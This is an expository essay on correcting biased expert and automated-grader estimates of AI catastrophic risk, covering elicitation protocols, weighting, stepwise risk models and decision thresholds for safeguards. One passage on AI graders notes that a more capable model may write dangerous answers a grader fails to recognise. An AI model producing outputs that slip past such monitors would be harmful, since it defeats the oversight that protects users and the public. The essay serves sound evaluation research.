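Discussion helps most when someone has misread a question or made a wild guess. One group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one member answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was high enough to raise the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

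In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method on 14 questions about the reef, such as water temperature and coral bleaching. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges typically contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

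These gains are real but small. All eight groups used the full protocol, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from simply thinking again. The subject was also favourable, because agencies monitor the reef regularly. Evaluators of a new AI model have much less history to go on.

Discussion also brings experts' estimates closer together without necessarily making them more accurate. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to ask two separate groups of cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal gang would be to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They then saw five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and, for each one, assumed it was the hardest the model could solve.

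For the fourth puzzle, the three people who answered in one group first gave 40%, 55% and 60%, and the two in the other group gave 32% and 35%. After discussion, the first group gave 55%, 60% and 60%, and both members of the second gave 33%. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. One group had convinced itself that such a model would greatly help gangs with little technical skill, while the other had decided that tidy puzzles reveal little about real attacks.

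A two-hour workshop with five people can't establish how discussion affects experts in general. But a company that had convened only the second group would have received a unanimous estimate of 33%. The order of the questions may also have biased the estimates. Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles kept getting harder. Shuffling the puzzles could avoid this.

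### What averaging removes

IDEA ends with an average, and a short formula gives the most that an average can achieve. Suppose each evaluator's error, in log-odds, is a shared bias b plus an independent random part with standard deviation σ. Averaging n evaluators cuts the variance of the random part to σ²/n but leaves the bias as it was, so the mean squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n.

Evaluators who state a third of the true odds have a bias of size 1.1. The table assumes that σ is 0.8.

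| Number of evaluators | Error from bias | Error from noise | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.64 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 0.16 | 1.37 |
| 16 | 1.21 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 |

Going from one evaluator to sixteen removes about a third of the mean squared error, and adding more would remove little of the rest. A single evaluator with half the bias would have a mean squared error of only 0.94. If a company with four evaluators can afford either to add twelve more or to investigate thoroughly why the current four give estimates that are too low, it should probably investigate.

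The formula underestimates noise when evaluators' random errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, because everyone read the same test report, sixteen evaluators bring the total down only to 1.55. The formula also assumes that huge errors are rare enough for σ to be finite. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts' single-number forecasts seem to have very fat-tailed errors, and uses simulations to show that averages from such distributions may never converge. Working in log-odds, or taking the median, limits the effect of one extreme answer.

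Evaluators also differ because some of them know more than others. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates this difference from other sources of error. In its model, an event happens if a hidden sum of signals is above zero, and each forecaster sees an imperfect version of that sum. Bias is the average gap between the forecaster's version and the true one. Information is how strongly the two vary together. Noise is the variation in the forecaster's version that is unrelated to the event. With enough forecasts and known outcomes, a statistician can estimate all three.

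These problems need different remedies. Averaging helps with noise, and better tests or better access to the AI model help with missing information, but a signed bias needs a correction. Satopää and colleagues applied the statistical model to forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training people, putting them in teams and selecting the best forecasters had all improved accuracy, in each case partly by reducing noise. This is encouraging for methods like IDEA, but it gives no reason to expect them to remove a shared bias.

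Extremising, a popular refinement, can make such a bias worse. It pushes the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1 by multiplying its log-odds by a number above one. Multiplying by two, for example, squares the odds. Analysts often do this because when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, each sensibly stays near the middle, and the average of their forecasts is too cautious. If five evaluators each find separate evidence of danger and each gives a probability of 70%, the combined evidence justifies more than 70%.

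| True probability | Biased panel's average | After doubling the log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% |

The panel again states a third of the true odds. In the last row, extremising happens to cancel the bias exactly. In the other two, it lowers an estimate that was already too low. Estimates of catastrophic risk are nearly always far below 50%, so a company that suspects its panel of understating the risk shouldn't extremise.

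### Cooke's classical model

Weighting experts equally gives a badly biased expert as much influence as an accurate one. The classical model, which the statistician Roger Cooke developed, sets the weights by testing the experts. Alongside the real questions, they answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn.

For each question, the expert gives a median, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, with chances of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. With 20 seed questions, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers should fall in these ranges, in that order.

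Cooke compares the expected shares pᵢ with the actual shares sᵢ by computing I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when they match. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates it as the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI.

| True answers in the four ranges, lowest to highest | Calibration score |
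| --- | --- |
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 7, 8, 4 | 0.13 |
| 0, 4, 10, 6 | 0.0007 |

The second and third experts both set their values too low, and the third's calibration score is almost 200 times smaller than the second's. Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and it depends mostly on calibration because information scores vary much less between experts. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. In the optimised version of the method, the analyst picks the cutoff that gives the pooled answer the best score on the seed questions.

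*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early validation in which Cooke and Goossens compared weighting schemes in 45 studies and Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of them. But they measured success with the method's own scoring formula, on the same seed questions that had determined the weights. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the result on the others. *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, an article in the magazine Resources, describes such a test by Eggstaff and colleagues and concludes from 62 studies that performance weighting is worthwhile. The magazine belongs to Resources for the Future, a research institute where Cooke has worked.

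*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of combining expert judgments, using data from 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, then taking the median, improved on the simplest method, an average of the experts' medians, by 46%. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which a company can do without seed questions.

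Critics doubt that the weights measure expertise. Bolger and Rowe argued in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to build a valid test of what an expert knows about the real question. The test also adds to the experts' work. For the clinical trial in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), three neurologists answered ten seed questions so that the researchers could weight their answers to five real ones.

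Another complaint is that the method can ignore most of the panel. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) reports that performance-based methods often give weight to only a very small minority of experts, and in many cases to only one. In simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that the optimised version put nearly all the weight on one or two people and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Without the optimisation, performance weights reduced the error score by 13% to 19%. Weighting by performance therefore works in these simulations, and the problem is tuning the cutoff too closely to a few seed questions.

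An AI company could write seed questions about tests it has run but not published, or about trials with human participants that are still under way. Such questions might have identified the virologists who overestimated novices' laboratory success in 2025. A panel weighted by reputation would have favoured those virologists. But a good score on the seed questions wouldn't show that someone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

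Weighting also can't correct a bias that every expert shares. If all eight members of a panel state a third of the true odds, they all score badly, and the pooled answer is too low whatever weights are used. The seed questions can still show which way the panel errs, because too many true answers will fall in the top range. A company could use that to adjust its trigger.

### Formulas and checklists

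OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its findings on "holistic judgment". Psychologists call this clinical prediction: an expert weighs all the facts in whatever way seems right. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines the facts. Paul Meehl compared the two in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), using about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after prison. In nearly all the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

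Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found much the same in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a review of 136 studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%.

Part of a formula's advantage is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts, so it avoids the noise that a tired or distracted judge introduces. It can also be free of signed bias, but only if someone has fitted it to a record of outcomes, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a formula that weights every relevant fact equally often predicts better than experts do. An AI company could use such a formula to rank its models by danger. This would improve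 discrimination, but it couldn't determine the score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

Structured professional judgment is a compromise between the two. Its best-known example is the HCR-20, which psychologists and psychiatrists use to assess whether a patient or prisoner is likely to be violent. It has 20 factors: ten about the person's history, five about their present state and five about the circumstances they will face. The assessor gathers evidence on every factor, rates whether it is present, considers how it matters for this particular person, and describes how violence might come about. The assessor then judges the risk to be low, moderate or high. No total score determines this rating, and one alarming factor can justify a rating of high.

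Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) reviewed violence assessments of this kind, together with purely statistical ones, in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour in 73 samples involving 24 827 people*. Of the people rated moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit violence, while 91% of those rated low risk did not. The ratings were informative, but more than half of the warnings were false alarms, so structure alone doesn't make a judgment well calibrated.

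Checklists are useful for AI evaluators mainly because they can target a known cause of bias. If everyone on a panel forgets to ask whether the testers gave the model enough computing power, a line on the form will remind them to ask, whereas adding more people to the panel won't help. Reviewers can also see from the completed form which factor two evaluators disagreed about.

### Splitting a risk into steps

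A risk estimate is easier to check when experts build it from smaller judgments. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They divide an attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the earlier ones did, and the product of these chances is the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

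The experts follow the IDEA protocol and answer for about five levels of AI capability. A computer then draws repeatedly from their ranges to produce a spread of total risks. One such risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

Splitting a risk estimate into separate probabilities helps people spot mistakes. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but it is hard to imagine anyone detecting the same errors in a single figure for total risk.

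The drawback is that small errors in the same direction multiply. If an attack requires five independent steps, each with a true 50% chance of success, and the experts put each at 40%, their estimates imply that the whole attack has about a 1% chance of success, when the true chance is about 3%.

| | Each step | All five steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In truth | 50% | 3.1% |
| As estimated | 40% | 1.0% |

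Few people would object to an estimate of 40% in place of 50%, but the same relative error at each of five steps makes the final estimate a third of the true one. With ten steps it would be about a ninth. If the errors were just as large but independent and equally likely to go either way, they would partly cancel, and the five-step estimate would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6.

A model's structure can add its own bias. When an attacker has several ways to reach a goal, modellers normally include a small extra probability for ways nobody thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which lowers the estimate. They also acknowledge that their method probably understates the total when damage is fat-tailed, meaning a few enormous losses make up much of the risk.

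Success at different steps can also have a common cause, such as the attacker's skill. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is then 50%, and multiplying the averages for two steps gives 25%. The true figure is 41%, because an attacker who passes the first step is probably skilled. The method accounts for this only if experts imagine an attacker who has already passed the first step when they estimate the second, and they may forget to.

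A Bayesian network deals with the problem explicitly, using a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. Attacker skill would be a node with arrows to both steps. When there is new evidence about one node, software updates the probabilities of all connected nodes.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose such networks for deciding when a model has passed a cyber threshold. Their phishing example has nodes for the realism of AI-written messages, the volume of attacks and the strength of defences. Some inputs could come from experiments, such as one in which an automated system got 54% of its targets to click a link, about as many as human experts did and far more than the 12% for traditional messages.

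Other inputs are less reliable. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for their products, which would bias a network towards false alarms. They also note that no data exist for checking a network's output on whether a risk is intolerable.

The largest trial of the stepwise method so far had similar limits. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven. For one kind, they compared estimates from human experts with estimates from AI models playing experts. The AI models gave similar probabilities but lower quantities, such as the number of attackers, so their estimates of total risk were lower too. Nobody knows which estimates were more accurate. Murray and colleagues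 advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Even so, a company whose panel errs in opposite directions on capability and practical effect needs separate numbers in order to correct each.

### Correcting an automated grader

Companies often use an AI model to grade the thousands of answers another model gives in a test. The grader's errors, unlike those in a panel's view of catastrophic risk, are measurable because people can grade a sample of the same answers.

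Two rates describe the grader. Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If a fraction θ of the answers are dangerous, the fraction flagged will be

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen solved this for θ in 1978, for use with medical screening tests:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

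Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% flags 70 of 1,000 answers as dangerous. The corrected share of dangerous answers is (0.07 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.06/0.59, or 10.2%. As a check, 102 dangerous answers would produce about 61 correct flags and 898 harmless ones about 9 false flags, for a total of 70. If the company's trigger is 10%, the raw figure of 7% is below it and the corrected figure is above it.

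*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply this correction to AI graders, estimating sensitivity and specificity from a sample labelled by people. If that sample is small, the corrected share can be very imprecise. For example, if the grader wrongly flagged 1 of 100 harmless answers in the sample, its true specificity could be from about 94.5% to almost 100%. Over that range, the corrected share in the earlier example runs from about 3% to 12%, even if the sensitivity estimate is exactly right.

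*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They calculated the margin of error by resampling both the papers and the two rates, so that the margin reflected the small size of the test sample.

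The correction fails when a grader misses nearly every defect. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge found no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, while human reviewers confirmed 23. With p at zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so it recovers none of the 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the result becomes unstable whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

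That paper also considers an alternative that starts with the share of dangerous answers people found in their sample and adjusts it according to how much the grader's flag rate on the full set differs from its rate on the sample. If the grader flags nothing in either, the estimate is the share people found.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same from one tested model to the next. A more capable model may write dangerous answers that the grader finds harder to recognise. The grader's sensitivity would then fall, and a correction based on the old rate would be too small for a model that is more dangerous. To guard against this, people need to label a fresh sample of answers from each new model.

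## Moving the trigger to offset a known bias

Even a well-run panel may keep understating risk. If the company knows roughly how far its evaluators' estimates fall short, it can leave the estimates alone and lower the trigger to match. It needs to know the true risk at which stronger safeguards become worth having, and the number its evaluators would give for that risk.

### The risk at which safeguards are worth their cost

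Doctors face the same choice when they can't be sure a patient is ill. Treatment helps a sick patient and harms a healthy one, so they should treat once illness is probable enough for the expected help to outweigh the expected harm. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) trace the first formal version of this argument in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer (1975).

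For an AI model, let p be the probability that it is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. If it isn't, adding them costs C, in delay, engineering and refused requests. If it is, they avert a loss, and L is that loss minus what the safeguards cost. Adding them has an expected gain of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so the company should add them when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

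p > C/(C + L).

With C = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the same formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one.

Only the ratio of L to C matters, and a simple question can elicit it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who wouldn't do more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor uses a threshold of 10%, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. A company could ask its leaders how many models they would protect needlessly to catch one that needed protection.

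L also depends on how well the safeguards work. In the example, an unprotected dangerous model does 10 units of harm, and safeguards that cost 1 unit prevent all of it, so L is 9. If they prevented only half the harm, L would be 5 − 1 = 4 and the threshold would rise to 20%. Weaker safeguards raise the threshold, which is a good reason to also calculate the threshold for stronger measures, such as holding the model back.

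Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against combining a probability and a loss that overlap. In medicine this happens when the event that defines a disease is also the one the treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of having a dangerous ability, a model with that ability has a 20% chance of causing an incident, and an incident costs 50. Safeguards that cost 1 and prevent all incidents are worth adding if the chance of the *ability* is above 10%, which is equivalent to the chance of an *incident* being above 2%. The model exceeds both thresholds, at 15% and 3%. But someone who compares the 3% with the 10% counts the 20% twice and wrongly leaves out the safeguards.

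### Restating the trigger in the evaluators' terms

The evaluators in the earlier example always state one third of the true odds. A true risk of 10% has odds of 1/9, so they state odds of 1/27, which is a probability of 1/28, or 3.6%. The company should therefore set its trigger at a stated risk of 3.6%. More generally, if evaluators divide the true odds by k, the trigger on their stated probability is

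C/(C + kL).

In log-odds, the trigger moves down by ln k. Here it moves by 1.10, from −2.20 to −3.30.

| True risk | Stated risk | Trigger at 10% | Trigger at 3.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.7% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 15% | 5.6% | No safeguards (missed trigger) | Safeguards |
| 40% | 18.2% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The bias changes only one of the three decisions. An estimate can be far from the true value and do no damage if both are on the same side of the trigger. For the 15% model, going without safeguards has an expected loss of 1.5, compared with 1 for adding them, so the mistake increases the expected loss by 0.5. The worst mistakes are on models whose true value is just below 25%, where each mistake increases the expected loss by about 1.5.

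The company could instead keep its trigger at 10% and correct the estimates by tripling the odds of each stated risk, which turns 5.6% back into 15%. This always leads to the same decision as lowering the trigger, because adding 1.10 to the estimate's log-odds has the same effect on the comparison as subtracting 1.10 from the trigger's.

If a company moves the trigger, it can announce the lower figure before anyone assesses the model, and nobody has to alter an expert's estimate. But outsiders may think the company considers 3.6% the highest acceptable risk, when it actually accepts up to 10%. Correcting the estimates avoids this confusion. It also lets the company correct each evaluator by a different amount or use the corrected figures in a larger calculation. Correcting the estimates is therefore probably better for a panel whose members have different biases, and moving the trigger is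 probably better for a stable panel with one well-measured bias.

With either method, the company mostly needs to know the bias near the trigger. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves a version of this for medical risk scores that rank patients correctly. Rescaling such a score can improve treatment decisions if, and only if, the score is inaccurate at the treatment threshold. Similarly, if evaluators state a true 60% as 33%, they still set off a trigger near 10%.

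### When the size of the bias is uncertain

A company will rarely know that the factor is exactly three. It may have good evidence only that evaluators divide the true odds by between 2 and 6, which puts the trigger between 1.8% and 5.3%. A model with a stated risk above 5.3% needs safeguards even if the factor is only 2, and one below 1.8% doesn't need them even if the factor is 6. Between those figures, the decision depends on how the company handles the uncertainty.

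A model with a stated risk of 2.5% falls in this gap. Its true risk is 4.9% if the factor is 2 and 13.3% if the factor is 6. The table shows the expected loss from each choice, assuming a loss of 1 for applying safeguards, whether or not the model needs them, and a loss of 10 for leaving a dangerous model unprotected.

| | True risk 4.9% | True risk 13.3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguards | 0.49 | 1.33 |
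| Safeguards | 1 | 1 |

If the company thinks the two factors are equally likely, it leaves safeguards off, because the average loss is 0.91 without them and 1 with them. If it wants to minimize the worst possible loss, it adds safeguards, because that loss is 1.33 without them and 1 with them. It could also minimize the worst regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. Adding safeguards leads to a regret of 0.51 if the true risk is 4.9%, and leaving them off leads to a regret of 0.33 if the true risk is 13.3%, so it would leave them off.

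Dominitz and Manski give a rule for minimising worst-case regret when only a probability's range is known: act if the midpoint is above the threshold. Here the midpoint is 9.1%, just below the 10% threshold. Each approach leads to a trigger on the stated risk.

| How the company chooses | Trigger |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest expected loss, factors of 2 and 6 equally likely | 2.8% |
| Lowest expected loss, 80% chance of a factor of 2 | 3.9% |
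| Lowest worst-case loss | 1.8% |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 2.8% |

Minimising worst-case loss amounts to assuming that the bias is as large as it could be. The trigger then depends entirely on the most pessimistic factor anyone will defend, and if that rose from 6 to 60, the trigger would fall to 0.2%. Minimising regret does take needless safeguards into account, and it happens to give the same answer as treating the two extremes as equally likely. But it is also sensitive to the ends of the range, and with a factor of up to 60 its trigger would be 0.4%. Expected loss is the best basis if there is real evidence about which factors are more likely. Without such evidence, regret seems a reasonable second choice, provided that someone has to justify the range.

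If the company knew nothing, the range would run from 0% to 100%. Its midpoint, 50%, is above 10%, so the company would add safeguards. Dominitz and Manski also note that if the decision-maker can treat some people and not others, the rule that minimises regret changes to treating only some. A company can't limit the damage in the same way by giving only some users an unprotected model, because one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

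More research on the evaluators could narrow the range. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) extended their method to diagnostic tests, which a doctor should use only when the probability of disease lies between a lower and an upper threshold. By the same logic, a study of the bias can affect the decision on this model only if the model's stated risk is between 1.8% and 5.3%.

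The best trigger depends heavily on whether the company knows the direction of the error. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out which threshold minimises worst-case regret when predictions could be wrong by up to a certain number of percentage points either way. If the right threshold under perfect calibration is 10%, it stays at 10% when the error is at most 10 points, falls to 5% when the error could be 15 points, and falls to zero at 20 points, so that everyone gets the treatment.

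The midpoint rule explains this pattern. If a stated 10% could be off by 5 points either way, the range is 5% to 15% and its midpoint is still 10%. The midpoint moves only when the range would otherwise extend below zero. The 10% threshold already accounts for a miss being nine times worse than a false alarm, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to lower the trigger.

Measuring the error in odds changes the trigger somewhat. If evaluators might either triple the true odds or divide them by three, the regret rule sets the trigger at 6.7%, because tripling the odds of a small probability moves it by more percentage points than dividing them by three. This change is much smaller than the drop to 3.6% for evaluators who always err downwards.

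Allowing for too much error can also make decisions worse. Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, using a statistical model to predict who would die within six months. When the model was trained on few patients, the adjusted thresholds led to better decisions than the standard ones. When it was trained on many and its predictions were better, a large allowance for error made decisions worse.

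### How much calibration a decision needs

Companies can't expect evaluators to be well calibrated at every level of risk, and recent theory suggests they don't have to be. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies how a cautious person should act on forecasts that pass some calibration checks but might fail others. The person considers every pattern of true risks that fits the checks and picks the rule with the best worst-case outcome across those patterns.

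A decision maker can take forecasts at face value if they meet a condition called decision calibration, which requires them to be right on average within each group of cases where they call for the same action. A 10% trigger creates two groups, models with a stated risk above 10% and models with a stated risk below it. In each group, the average stated risk has to equal the share of models that turn out to be dangerous. A forecast that serves several decisions can also be taken at face value if it passes the checks for each of them.

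The biased evaluators fail this test. They put two of the three example models below 10%, with an average estimate of 3.1%, but the average true risk of those two is 8.5%. Their estimates pass after the company multiplies the odds by three.

Kiyani and colleagues show only that when a company knows just the averages, no rule has a better worst case than trusting the forecasts. Those averages can hide large errors. Evaluators might forecast a 3% risk for half of the models they rate low-risk and 9% for the other half, when the true risks are 11% and 1%. Both averages are 6%, so the forecasts pass the check for low-risk models, but the company leaves every 11% model unprotected. If it learned that the forecasts ranked the two halves in the wrong order, it could easily do better.

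They also cover forecasts that are right on average within bands of stated risk, whatever decision the forecasts are for. The cautious rule is to treat every case in a band as having the band's average risk. If the models with stated risks between 5% and 20% turn out to be dangerous 12% of the time, all of them get safeguards, including one with a stated risk of 6%. This loses detail, but the company doesn't have to trust small differences between stated risks.

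This kind of caution reduced performance only slightly in two experiments with neural networks, although these used a weaker form of calibration. One network predicted demand for rental bicycles and the other predicted house prices. When conditions stayed the same, the cautious rule did 2% worse than trusting the forecasts for bicycles and 4% worse for house prices. When the researchers altered the outcomes to do the most damage to someone who trusted the forecasts, while still meeting the calibration condition, the cautious rule did 5% and 7% better.

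The theory assumes that a decision-maker chooses from a fixed set of actions and cares only about average results, which may not describe a company facing a catastrophe. It also takes the calibration as given. To check even two averages, a company needs to see how a fair number of judgments turned out. It could do this for hacking tests or seed questions, but not for catastrophes.

### What an uncorrected bias costs

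Calibration scores don't show how much harm a bias does to decisions. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that does, called net benefit. It is the number of correct alarms minus a penalty for each false alarm, divided by the number of cases:

net benefit = (correct alarms − false alarms × C/L) / number of cases.

With C = 1 and L = 9, nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of one correct alarm. The next table applies this to 100 imaginary models, of which 20 have a true risk of 2%, 60 have 15% and 20 have 40%. On average, 17.4 of them need stronger safeguards. The evaluators again state one third of the true odds.

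| Rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed triggers | Net benefit per 100 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards for none | 0 | 0 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Trigger at 10% | 8 | 12 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Safeguards for all | 17.4 | 82.6 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Trigger at 3.6% | 17 | 63 | 0.4 | 10.0 |

The company does worse with the uncorrected trigger than if it had ignored its evaluators and protected every model, even though the evaluators rank the models perfectly.

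In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers looked at when this happens. They simulated groups of 500,000 patients in which 1%, 20% or 70% had the disease, with predictions that ranged from poor to nearly perfect at telling sick patients from healthy ones. They then distorted the predictions, for example by adding a constant to the log-odds, and compared the net benefit of using them with that of treating everyone or no one.

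Every kind of miscalibration lowered net benefit. When the predictions understated risk, using them could be worse than treating everyone, but only if the treatment threshold was below the share of patients who had the disease. When they overstated risk, using them could be worse than treating no one if the threshold was above that share. Miscalibration did less damage when the threshold was close to that share, and when the predictions distinguished well between patients with and without the disease.

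The figures below come from applying their setup to a 10% threshold and a disease that affects 20% of patients. In the biased case, the stated log-odds are 1 too low, so the stated odds are about 2.7 times too small. Discrimination is again the share of pairs ranked correctly.

| Discrimination | Net benefit per 100, calibrated | Net benefit per 100, biased | Net benefit per 100, treating everyone |
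| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.76 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.92 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 11.1 |

The same bias causes almost six times as much loss in the top row as in the bottom one. Good discrimination spreads the cases out, so fewer of them have a true risk close enough to the threshold for the bias to change the decision.

These results apply to AI only by analogy, and dangerous models may be much rarer than 10%, which would matter a lot. In that case, evaluators who understate risk would still miss triggers, but relying on them couldn't be worse overall than protecting everything, because protecting everything would produce so many false alarms.

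A company is unlikely to discover a shared bias by comparing panels. In a study of patients from many cohorts, *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* found that poor calibration within cohorts lowered each prediction model's net benefit but had little effect on the difference between models with similar errors. Two panels that both understate risk may likewise look equally good.

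### Where one shift isn't enough

A single lower trigger works if everyone has the same bias. Suppose a panel has two evaluators, one accurate and one who states a third of the true odds. The average of their log-odds is too low by 0.55 (half of ln 3), so the right trigger for the pair is 6.0%. If the accurate evaluator is away and the company keeps that trigger, the other won't report 6.0% until the true risk reaches 16%. The company can avoid this by correcting each person's estimate before averaging, but it then needs a track record for each person.

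The bias may also depend on what the evaluators are judging. Rothblum and Yona's brain-injury model was well calibrated for patients as a whole, but much less so for those who had been short of oxygen. For some treatment thresholds, doctors would have done better ignoring its predictions for that group. A more conservative threshold effectively removed the harm. Similarly, a company that measured its evaluators' bias on hacking shouldn't assume that the bias is the same for biology.

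A bias can even change direction between low risks and high ones. Van Calster and Vickers describe such errors with the equation

log-odds of true risk = a + b × (log-odds of stated risk).

Evaluators who divide the odds by three have a = 1.10 and b = 1. If b is less than 1, evaluators' estimates are too extreme, so they understate small risks and overstate large ones. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for instance, they state the square of the true odds, reporting a true 70% as 84% and a true 10% as 1.2%. The right trigger for a true risk of 10% is therefore 1.2%. But a company that had tested them only on events with a true probability of about 70% would think they exaggerate the odds by a factor of 2.3. It would raise its trigger to 21%, and models with true risks of up to 34% would go without safeguards.

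Van Calster and Vickers found this pattern in real data. They built a statistical model from the records of 150 Norwegian patients with testicular cancer to predict whether the tissue left after chemotherapy was harmless, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, where b was 0.53. For thresholds up to 15%, using the model was worse than assuming all the tissue was harmless, and for thresholds from 65% to 90%, it was worse than assuming none was. After they corrected the whole curve, the model was no longer worse than these assumptions at either end. A constant shift would have improved the results at one end and worsened them at the other.

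Moving the trigger doesn't help if evaluators can't tell riskier models from safer ones. If they report 5% for every model, a trigger below 5% protects all of them and a trigger above it protects none. Dominitz and Manski found a similar pattern in their calculations for predictions from badly specified statistical models. When they put no restriction on how the true risk varied from group to group, many combinations of prediction and threshold led to large regret. When they assumed the risk could only rise from one group to the next, well-chosen thresholds often reduced the worst-case regret almost to zero. So a company should check that its evaluators rank models roughly in order of risk before it spends much effort estimating the size of their bias.

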